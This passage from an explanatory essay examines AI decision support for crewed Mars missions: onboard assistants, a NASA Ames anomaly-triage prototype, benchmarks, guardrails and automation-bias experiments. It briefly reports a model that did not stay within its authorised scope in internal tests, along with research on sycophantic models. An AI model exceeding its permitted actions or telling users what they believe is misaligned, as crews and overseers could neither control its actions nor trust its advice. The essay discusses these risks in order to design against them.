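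Later systems removed that dependence. In 2024 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a language model on Spaceborne Computer-2, a machine built from commercial parts aboard the station. In 2025 it worked with Meta to run a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 there. The purpose was to let astronauts ask questions about technical documents without a link to the ground.

In July 2025, China's space station received Wukong AI, a question-and-answer assistant built on a Chinese open-source language model and adapted for spaceflight. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the following month that the crew had used it to support a spacewalk. One part of the system runs aboard the station for immediate questions, and another runs on the ground for longer analysis. On the way to Mars, only the onboard part could answer within minutes.

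These flights showed that crews can use such assistants in orbit and that a modern language model can run there. The flights are weak evidence that crews work better with the assistants. An astronaut might also open the wrong valve on the advice of an assistant that can only answer questions.

### Assistants tested on Earth

Daphne-AT, an assistant from Texas A&M University, handles more of the response to an anomaly. It monitors simulated telemetry for abnormal readings, compares the symptoms with a database of known anomalies and ranks the possible causes. It then recommends a procedure, which a person carries out. The university's researchers tested it in the laboratory and with crews living in HERA, a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. They reported that laboratory participants performed better and had a lower workload with the assistant than without it.

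That is encouraging for familiar faults. But matching symptoms with known anomalies cannot identify a cause that nobody has entered, and planners worry most about faults that designers did not foresee. With unforeseen faults, the assistant might still save time by ruling out familiar causes.

NASA and Google have built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, designed to help a crew member treat a patient when no doctor is aboard and Earth is too far away to help. It accepts speech, text and images. In 2025, three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed it on three scenarios. They judged its evaluation and treatment plan 88% likely to be correct for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain.

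These percentages are the physicians' ratings of three cases, so the 88% for the ankle case does not mean that the assistant would be right about 88% of ankle cases. The lowest rating was for flank pain, the most worrying of the three complaints because it can come from a kidney stone or an infection. The assistant ran on Google's cloud service, so a version for Mars would first have to fit on a computer aboard the ship.

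COSMIC is a language-model companion with an animated face, meant to reduce stress and loneliness. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues report unpublished pilot data from simulated missions in which average loneliness fell from 40.4 to 36.6 on a standard scale, and stress fell from 18.4 to 17.0. The pilot had no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from the crew's relief that the mission was ending. Users found the companion easy to understand but gave it slightly negative ratings for novelty and stimulation, which is a poor sign for a companion that has to stay engaging for two years.

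### A false alarm aboard the station

Software advice is most valuable when a crew does not know whether an alarm is real. In *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026), the pilot Victor Glover recalls that during Artemis II, a warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. A Mars crew would have to judge such a warning alone.

On 14 January 2015, a false alarm on the space station indicated that toxic ammonia was leaking into the cabin through a heat exchanger, the danger that engineers had narrowly avoided after the Loop A failure. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian segment. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes a prototype built at NASA's Ames Research Center and based on this well-documented incident.

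Controllers then noticed that there were no other signs of a leak. They traced the alarm to a faulty indication from a multiplexer/demultiplexer, a computer that passes sensor readings and commands between the station's equipment and its main computers. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and air measurements showed no ammonia.

The prototype is meant to help a crew reach the same conclusion without controllers. A language model coordinates the investigation, while separate deterministic programs keep the official record of the vehicle's state, estimate how likely each cause is and carry out critical commands.

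Lopez-Francos and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of action. An *epistemic action* gathers information, such as asking the crew a question or photographing a pipe. An *operational action* changes the vehicle or commits the crew to a serious response. The language model can propose epistemic actions from a fixed list, and another program checks each request against its permissions. Operational actions need the crew's approval, except for safing, which puts the vehicle into a safe state.

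The demonstration followed the 2015 alarm from start to finish:

1. Simulated telemetry set off the alarm. A diagnostic program ranked three possible causes: a real ammonia leak, a false instrument reading and a harmless temperature disturbance.
2. A small talking robot alerted the crew and confirmed that they were isolated. It asked whether anyone had noticed irritation, haze, droplets or strange equipment behaviour. Their answers changed the ranking, but the system kept the module closed because they could not rule out a leak.
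3. The diagnostic program called for a measurement near the heat exchanger. The permission check rejected sending a person, so a mobile robot drove to a mock equipment rack.
4. The robot took a photograph and returned a simulated reading of no ammonia. A vision model described the photograph, and the system kept the original image as the main evidence.
5. A false reading became the leading explanation. The talking robot told the crew which evidence had changed the ranking, and another program retrieved a prewritten reset procedure.
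6. After the crew approved, a deterministic program reset the mock component and the telemetry cleared. A separate check found no ammonia, and the decision to return stayed with the crew.

The robot's sensor is the most useful part of the design because it does not depend on the equipment that may be giving false readings. The hourly position checks on the Royal Majesty relied on the same equipment that was giving the false readings.

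A clean reading still doesn't prove that the module is safe. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of a real leak after the crew have answered, and that the robot would miss a real leak one time in ten because the gas had drifted elsewhere. If the sensor never gives false alarms, a clean reading lowers the chance of a leak to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

That makes a false alarm the far more likely explanation, but the remaining risk is too high to send four people back in without protection. The prototype therefore requires an independent measurement of the cabin air before anyone returns. It also records "measured and found nothing" separately from "failed to measure", which a tired crew could easily confuse.

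The demonstration showed that the parts work together, but not that they diagnose faults better than a crew alone. The telemetry and ammonia reading were simulated, and the correct cause was one of three listed from the start. Lopez-Francos and colleagues say they have not measured whether the system improves diagnosis or human performance. They suggest doing so in simulated missions such as CHAPEA, in which volunteers live in a mock Mars habitat.

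The limits on authority are sensible. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is a good reason to enforce an onboard agent's limits outside the model. The prototype does this for actions, but the language model still writes the explanations the crew rely on when approving them. A misleading explanation could therefore lead the crew to authorise a mistake that the model could not have made alone.

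### Three language models and ten anomalies

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 test of how often three language models choose the right response to a spacecraft fault. Each model faced ten scenarios, which gave the communication delay, the time before the situation became critical, a numerical description of the fault and a fixed set of responses. The model had to choose one response and state its confidence. The researchers asked each question three times at each of two randomness settings, for 180 answers in all.

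At the lower setting, Llama-3.3-70B's majority answer was correct in 80% of the ten scenarios, Qwen3-A22B's in 60% and DeepSeek-V3's in 50%. These scores are very uncertain because there were so few scenarios. A score of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, and five out of ten with one from 19% to 81%, so the test can't show which model is best.

Two models mistakenly chose to correct a drifting clock immediately, although the correction would not have been worth the lost observing time. DeepSeek made the mistake of keeping all the scientific instruments running on a probe that had 10% too little power. The models' average stated confidence was 84% when they were right and 82% when they were wrong, so a crew could not have used it to spot bad answers.

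The test provides a fixed list of options, and choosing from a list is much easier than working out what could be on it, so the test is a poor guide to unforeseen faults. A list drawn up before the Loop A failure would not have included regulating the temperature with a different valve, because engineers had not yet developed the tools for it.

The scenarios also came from uncrewed missions, including satellites, underwater minesweepers and buoys on Saturn's moon Titan. Always choosing the most cautious response scored 0%, so that response was never the right one. Aboard a crewed ship, the most cautious response would often be right, as it was when the station's crew left the module first and investigated afterwards. A model that does well in this test might therefore be too likely to keep things running when lives are at stake.

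Newer models would probably score higher, because language models have improved greatly since Llama-3.3 came out in 2024. The low scores therefore don't prove that AI can't do this work. A high score wouldn't be enough to prove that it can, since the test has only ten multiple-choice questions.

de Curtò and colleagues conclude that the models answer fast enough for use on a spacecraft, because the average response took 1.96 seconds against a budget of two. But the models ran in a commercial cloud service. The timing doesn't show how long a spacecraft's computer would take.

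### What NASA is still looking for

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026), NASA requested information from American companies and laboratories, due by 18 February, on what they could offer for diagnosing faults without help from Earth. The agency was interested in software that detects anomalies, infers their causes, predicts how soon they will have an effect, and writes and checks new procedures. The software also has to show a crew working under pressure how it reached its conclusions.

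NASA is testing candidate technologies on simulated data, in testbeds and with data from the space station's systems, including power distribution, urine processing and carbon dioxide removal. These tests may show whether software can recognise real faults in real equipment, but a method that works on one scrubber may not work on a ship with a different design. NASA therefore asked for methods that apply across many systems and keep working with limited computing, intermittent data and a changing vehicle. It made the request for planning only and offered no contract.

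*Advanced System Engineering Approaches to Emerging Challenges in Planetary and Deep-Space Exploration* (2025) proposes using language models to devise new troubleshooting steps for unforeseen failures. It describes prototypes that use less than 15 watts and keep 94% of the full model's capability. The 94% figure is weak evidence of their value to a crew, because the missing 6% could include the ability to diagnose a rare fault.

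### Computing power and radiation

Charged particles in space can flip a bit in a computer's memory or gradually damage its circuits. Radiation-tolerant computers resist this but are usually far less powerful than commercial ones. The main computer of the Perseverance rover on Mars has 256 megabytes of working memory. The language model in the Ames prototype has 26 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. At one byte each, they would need about 26 gigabytes, or about 100 times the rover's memory. The prototype ran on a powerful desktop computer.

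The International Space Station already hosts a commercial computer, Spaceborne Computer-2. A Mars ship could likewise run AI on a commercial computer and keep essential functions on radiation-hardened ones, so that a crash of the AI computer would not stop life support. But the station orbits inside Earth's magnetic field, which blocks much of the radiation a Mars crew would face. A solar storm on the way could disable the AI computer and cause faults in other equipment at the same time, so the crew might lose the AI when they needed it to help with those faults.

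Errors that don't crash the software may be harder to deal with. A flipped bit in one of a language model's billions of parameters might slightly change an answer without any sign of a fault. Designers could run two copies and compare them, as Orion does with its flight software, but this takes twice the hardware and power. They would also have to remove the deliberate randomness from the model's answers, or the copies would often disagree even when both were working correctly.

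### Few failures to learn from

Machine-learning models need examples of failures to train on, but spacecraft rarely fail in the same way twice. Even the space station's database of problems yielded only 35 high-priority malfunctions. A new ship would leave with no failure records of its own for training the models.

Software can learn what normal operation looks like and flag any departure from it. Lockheed Martin took this approach with Orion's test data, and the software established more than 22 billion relationships among the sensors. This method can detect a fault that nobody has seen before, but it shows only that something has changed, not why.

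Monitoring so many relationships also risks constant false alarms. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of looking abnormal by accident, a single check of all 22 billion would produce about 22 false alerts. Designers can reduce the number by having the system alert the crew only when several related readings change together, but this may delay detection of a small fault. Normal readings will also change as pumps wear and the crew make repairs.

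### Updates that arrive late

On Earth, developers can correct a faulty AI model within hours. de Curtò and colleagues modelled a radio link from Mars to Earth that carries 64 kilobits a second. When Mars is on the far side of the Sun, the link works only if the rate drops to 4 kilobits a second. Sending a 26-gigabyte model would take about 38 days at the higher rate and about 20 months at the lower rate. A crewed ship should have a much faster connection, but it still couldn't receive updates during a complete blackout.

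Engineers could usually send a corrected document or a small change to the model instead of a whole new model. But even a small update can cause trouble if it alters behaviour the crew have learned to expect. Astronauts who know that the assistant often misreads one pressure sensor may keep correcting for that error after an update has fixed it, or miss a new one. The safest time to change the model is therefore when nothing is wrong and the crew have time to try out the new version.

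### Testing a system that learned its behaviour

Tremper (2026) concludes in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to keep travellers safe. Better models could soon make this conclusion outdated, but engineers would still need a way to show that a particular model is safe to rely on.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) explains why learned spacecraft controllers are difficult to verify. Traditional testing checks that rule-based software runs correctly on the flight hardware. It often replays recorded data, so engineers can't see how the software's decisions change what happens next. A learned controller can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those it was trained on. Engineers can prove mathematically how a neural network will behave, but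 only for small problems over short periods.

Engineers can build confidence in a learned controller by testing it in stages. Hobbs and colleagues did this with one that decided where a small uncrewed satellite should point. The controller had to keep a sensor facing its target without pointing the sensor within 45 degrees of the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the satellite's type of processor and eight with more of its hardware. In the processor tests, they found an error in the pointing calculation and discovered that the controller was sending commands too often. In orbit, the controller behaved much as it had on the ground and turned the sensor away when the Sun appeared too close to the target.

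A second program, the watchdog, used the network's internal activity to predict how well the controller would perform. When the team later applied it to the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. That would give a crew enough time to prepare to take over, but this was a single case, and the satellite missed its target for a good reason.

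This success does not carry over easily to a language model that diagnoses faults. Controllers of this type are much smaller, typically with two to six hidden layers of up to 512 units each, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The largest would have about 1.3 million connections between those layers, and the language model in the Ames prototype has roughly 20,000 times as many parameters. It also has to deal with anything an astronaut might say, while the satellite's controller handled only a few measurements.

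Engineers can also add a guardrail to a learned controller: a separate program that blocks or changes unsafe commands. A simple guardrail can check at every moment that a sensor stays at least 45 degrees from the Sun. But it can't check an AI's diagnosis that a heat exchanger is leaking, because the crew don't yet know whether it is. A guardrail could stop the AI from restarting the ventilation without permission, but only new evidence, such as an independent measurement of the air, could show that the diagnosis was wrong.

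## Do people follow AI advice when it is wrong?

A crew may act on the software's diagnosis even when they have an independent measurement that contradicts it. This is an example of automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. An astronaut makes a *commission error* if she shuts down a healthy pump because the software flagged it as faulty, and an *omission error* if she overlooks a failing pump because the software raised no alert.

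Omission errors happen largely because people check less often when they are busy and the automation is reliable. Commission errors are harder to explain that way, because the advice itself draws attention to the problem. A person may follow the advice without looking at the other readings, look at them and discount them, or look without taking them in.

### Wrong instructions and faultless gauges

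Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people performed the same simulated cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) calls it the first study to make that comparison directly. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

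| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students knew that the aid made mistakes, and even overestimated how often, but they still followed it when the gauges showed that it was wrong. The aid was 94% reliable, both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, while the students' average estimates were about 81% and 82%, respectively. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

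The aid still improved the total score. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave 83.0 correct responses on average, and the others gave 71.9. On the other 12, the averages were about 5.6 and 11.8. The aid therefore gained about 11.2 correct responses and lost about 6.2. If a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88, the aid does more harm than good. Spacecraft software designers need to know how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as the overall score.

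### Professional pilots and two-person crews

Professional pilots also follow wrong alerts. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flights, experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

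Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An astronaut who says she checked the pressure before closing a valve may therefore sincerely believe it and be wrong, so crews and trainers need a log of what people looked at.

In the same experiment, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

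In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka found that 48 pairs did no better than 48 students working alone. The second person in each pair helped monitor the displays while also doing multiplication problems. Overall, the one- and two-person crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

The experiment also tested three kinds of training. Crews who had learned that they *could* verify instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Crews who had learned that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Crews who had learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. None of the three kinds of training reduced the number of missed events, and adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no effect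 on either kind of error.

Students doing arithmetic are a poor model of two astronauts who have practised cross-checking each other for years. A parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it can't show whether a second person reduces the bias, only that one doesn't eliminate it.

### Doctors and language models

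The strongest recent experiments on wrong AI advice come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

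Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the drop in score on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the average also includes people who never saw the bad advice.

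The trial is good evidence that a model's errors can still mislead physicians who have taken a short course. It doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did compared with having no AI, because both groups had AI. Some of the difference may be the benefit that good advice gave the other group.

A second experiment does compare physicians with and without advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. After judging whether each source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

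When CORA was wrong, the physician sometimes gave up an answer that had been right. She kept her right answer in 23 of 25 cases where she thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where she thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random. Wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more plausible anyway, and physicians who were already half persuaded may have been more willing to see support in the source. But the difference is large, and it gives designers a reason not to treat a citation alone as a safeguard. For example, an onboard assistant could cite a real page of the pump manual that describes a different fault with similar symptoms.

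Harm from wrong advice was rarer in a trial of AI for examining lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. This may be because pathologists are experts at reading the images and could judge the evidence directly. The AI may also have made many of its errors on cases that the pathologists would have got wrong without it, which would not count as harm from the AI.

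### Does a person improve on the AI's answer?

Keeping a person in charge relies on her catching some of the AI's mistakes without rejecting too much of its good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 earlier experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combinations tended to lose accuracy when the task was to make a decision.

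Those experiments mostly predate current language models, but later medical trials suggest something similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In 2024 Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI helped whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but again the combination was not clearly better than AI alone.

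The dermatology figures imply that CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it. The physicians' final answers were right 31 times when CORA was wrong, but wrong 67 times when CORA was right. The questions came from published benchmarks, which the underlying model may have seen in training, so CORA's advantage could be smaller with new patients.

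Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that a person corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Her review makes the final decision more accurate only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *r*

If the AI is right 95% of the time and a crew member corrects half of its errors, she improves the overall result only if she wrongly changes fewer than 2.6% of its right answers. If the AI is right only half of the time, she can wrongly change almost half of its right answers and still improve the result. A human check is therefore most useful for unfamiliar faults, where the AI is likely to be wrong more often. A high score on familiar medical cases doesn't show that a crew should defer to the AI when something unforeseen breaks.

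The formula weights every error equally. A commander might reasonably accept slightly worse average accuracy if her review prevents the few mistakes that would kill the crew. But she has to be good at catching those particular mistakes, and an average from medical trials doesn't measure that ability.

### Why advice from a language model can be harder to check

A pressure alarm signals one problem, which a crew can check against another pressure gauge, but a language model can give a diagnosis with a page of reasons, some true and some false. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's output seem more credible, but does not measure this. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Testing whether fluency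 itself is responsible would require giving people the same wrong diagnosis with the same reasons, written well for some and badly for others.

A model may also agree with whatever the user already thinks, a tendency called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested. Newer models may do it less, but a crew would need to know how much theirs does it, because the model's agreement is little evidence that the crew is right if it would have agreed anyway.

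Suppose an astronaut thinks there is a 50% chance that a valve is stuck, and asks the model whether she is right. If the model agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her estimate only to 60%. Now suppose she doesn't tell the model her guess, and it diagnoses a stuck valve 90% of the time when the valve is stuck and 10% of the time when it is fine. The same diagnosis should then raise her estimate to 90%. The model's answer might read the same in both cases, so she should give it the readings and keep her theory to herself until it has answered.

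The crew might instead ask a second model. That helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. If the second is wrong half of the time when the first is, both will be wrong in 5%. Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of test questions, two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. If two models agreed on a wrong diagnosis, the crew would have less reason to look further than if it had asked only one.

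Sharma and Kim measured what models do, but how often sycophancy or shared errors would mislead a trained crew also depends on what else the crew checks.

### When people ignore good advice

People can also rely on a machine too little, by not using it in situations that it would handle better than they would. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call this undertrust. They report that one mistake can quickly destroy trust, and that frequent false alarms can lead people to switch a system off.

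The physicians who used CORA erred more often by trusting it too little than by trusting it too much. In 171 decisions, CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt the right answer. Physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong. Designers who worried only about too much trust would overlook the larger source of error.

Rare faults make false alarms difficult to avoid. Suppose that a cabin leak occurs on one day in 500, and that a detector catches 99% of leaks but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the leak is real is

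(0.002 × 0.99) / (0.002 × 0.99 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 17%

About five alarms in six will be false, so a crew that learns from experience will come to expect a false alarm and will usually be right. But it should still respond if the expected harm from ignoring the alarm is greater than the harm from responding. At a 17% chance of a real leak, that means responding whenever a missed leak would do more than about six times as much harm as an unnecessary response. This rule clearly justifies closing a hatch for half an hour, but it might not justify abandoning a module permanently, so the crew would want more evidence before doing that.

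A crew can match their reliance to an alarm's performance and still respond to it more often than it is true. When a false alarm on the International Space Station indicated an ammonia leak in 2015, the crew were right to isolate themselves, because the leak might have been real and they could reverse the response.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter shows how designers can keep unnecessary interventions rare. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Hobbs and Li write that it acts only after a human pilot would have acted, so it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. It has been in service since 2014 and has been credited with saving 13 pilots.

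Its success doesn't carry over easily to an assistant that diagnoses faults. The system uses no machine learning and has one simple manoeuvre for one danger. Waiting until the last moment also suits a plane that can recover in seconds, but a crew with a slow leak benefits from an early warning, even if some such warnings are false.

### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

Designers often try to reduce over-reliance by having the AI explain its answers, but the medical evidence for this is discouraging. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. CORA's citations helped physicians accept right answers but made them worse at resisting wrong ones.

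An AI's explanation is more useful if it leads to a test that could prove it wrong. An AI that says the heat exchanger is probably leaking because the readings match a known pattern gives an astronaut little to check. It could add that a leak should have lowered the pressure in the ammonia tank since noon, which she can check on a gauge. This recommendation is based on logic more than on experiments, and the test helps only if the gauge works independently of the readings that the AI used.

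Showing the AI's confidence might help people decide which answers to check. In *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but that this alone did not improve their decisions. People also need knowledge that the AI lacks, or they will have no better answer when its confidence is low.

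A display can also show the AI's baseline accuracy alongside its confidence in each case. A team that included Sheikh and Alizai designed a randomized trial of this approach for AI-trained physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. The trial's display, described in Decentrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, colour-codes the confidence signal. That signal seems more promising than the accuracy figure, because Skitka's students already thought their aid was less reliable than it was, and telling them its true record could have made them trust it more.

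Displaying an AI's confidence doesn't help astronauts spot its mistakes if it is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The three language models tested on spacecraft faults were almost equally confident in both cases. Designers would have to show that the AI's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on the ship's own faults, and there may be few real faults to test it on.

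### Judging first, and seeing the evidence

Another remedy is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, used this order in a Mars landing experiment. People recruited online played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to send a probe to the surface along a proposed path. The experiment had two rounds of 90 people each, and each person made ten decisions.

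Each decision went through several steps:

1. Two-thirds of the people saw the conditions for the landing: the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Half of these people also had to answer questions about what they saw. The remaining third saw none of it.
2. People who had seen the conditions judged whether they were safe, and then learned the computer's judgement.
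3. Everyone saw six charts of the proposed path, covering matters such as speed, heating and acceleration. Half of the people had to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain.
4. Everyone decided whether to go ahead, saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision.

In the first round, the computer's recommendation was always right, and people's final choices matched it about 90% of the time, whether or not they had seen the conditions. In the second round, the recommendation was right only 60% of the time. It failed in particular weather conditions, which the experimenters did not reveal.

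When the computer was wrong, people who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it, and their agreement fell towards 40% as they engaged more with the information. They also reported more effort and mental demand. More interaction does not necessarily help, since marking the charts did not significantly improve decisions. People who marked them also tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating.

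Neither the experiment nor the CORA study can show whether judging first helped, because everyone in both did it. In the CORA study, answering first did not always stop physicians from following wrong advice. Physicians who had committed to a right answer abandoned it in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first and as a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources.

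The Mars experiment tested the value of seeing the relevant evidence, and it made that evidence unusually useful. The computer's errors depended on the weather, which was among the conditions some people were shown. Those people also learned the computer's judgement of the conditions, which was always right even when its final recommendation was wrong. On a real ship, the AI's errors may depend on something that no display shows.

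Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the task was simple, that the errors were designed so that novices could detect them, and that people worked with the computer only briefly. Even so, the people who knew most about the conditions agreed with wrong advice about two times in five.

Skitka's students had even better evidence, since their gauges were always right, but they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. One explanation is that the Mars experiment made people look at the evidence before the advice arrived. But the students also had a joystick task and only ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while the people in the Mars experiment had no time limit. An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing only whether the advice came before or after the evidence.

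Even if making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice doesn't make people more accurate, it lets the crew see when they disagree with the AI, so they know where to spend time checking. It also gives them practice at diagnosis. But it takes time, so a crew could use it for a slowly failing scrubber but not for a fault that needs a response within seconds.

### From clinics and simulators to a crew

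There is little direct evidence about astronauts. The US Air Force's satellite-autonomy programme built a control interface based on research into trust, but *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) left tests of its effectiveness to future work. Most of the experiments above lasted less than a day and used problems with known answers, so their error rates should not be used directly to calculate a Mars crew's risk.

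A crew might resist bad advice better than the people in these experiments. Astronauts train together for years, know their ship and could die if they got a serious decision wrong, while a physician in a trial loses nothing by misdiagnosing an invented patient. The pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, which suggests that caring about the outcome could help. But fear and time pressure can make it harder to consider another explanation, and no experiment can ethically put people in the same danger to find out which effect is stronger.

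In other ways a crew would be worse placed than the dermatologists, who were answering questions in their own field. Four astronauts would have to judge advice on dozens of systems, few of which any of them knows deeply. Even experts can be misled. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

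The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a ship's assistant should be. Errors were planted in three of six cases, or in four of ten decisions, which gave people a chance to notice that the AI was often wrong. A crew whose assistant had been right for eight months would have no such warning, and might follow its first serious mistake more readily than the physicians did. However, such a reliable assistant would also make fewer mistakes.

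The physicians in the Pakistani trial could also turn to other medical resources when they doubted ChatGPT. With a round-trip communication delay of 40 minutes, astronauts facing a more urgent problem would have only their instruments, their documents and one another. If the problem can wait, engineers on Earth can give a second opinion, but the crew should send them the raw readings before the AI's diagnosis. Otherwise the engineers may start from the same wrong answer, and their opinion will not be independent.

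## Which spacecraft tasks should the AI hold, and which should the crew keep?

Engineers on Earth can give a second opinion only if the problem can wait for it, and some problems can't even wait for an astronaut to wake up. Designers therefore need to know how much time a task allows before they decide who should do it. The evidence from accidents, experiments and spaceflight suggests five criteria in all:

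- *Time to effect*: how soon does the fault cause irreversible harm?
- *Reversibility*: can the crew undo the action if it turns out to be wrong?
- *Independent checking*: can the crew test the result without relying on the same software or sensors?
- *Novelty*: how likely is a situation that the designers did not foresee?
- *Skill loss*: would the crew lose the ability to do the task if software always did it?

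This list is a synthesis of that evidence, not an established method, and nobody has tested whether designers who use it build safer ships.

Time to effect determines who can act. If more than one party can, the next three criteria help to choose between them, favouring software when the crew can easily undo the action and check the result, and when the situation will probably be familiar. Skill loss seldom changes who should do a task from day to day, but it determines how often the crew must practise it.

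NASA already has long lists of tasks to divide between the crew and the AI. *Generalizable Skills and Knowledge for Exploration Missions* (Stuster, Adolf and colleagues, 2019) lists 1,125 tasks for a 30-month Mars expedition, grouped into 158 summary tasks. Sixty experts rated these for frequency, difficulty to learn and importance. The ratings help trainers decide what to teach, but they don't show who should do a task. For example, aborting a launch and repairing a pump are both rare and important, but the abort has to be automatic, while the repair has to be done by hand.

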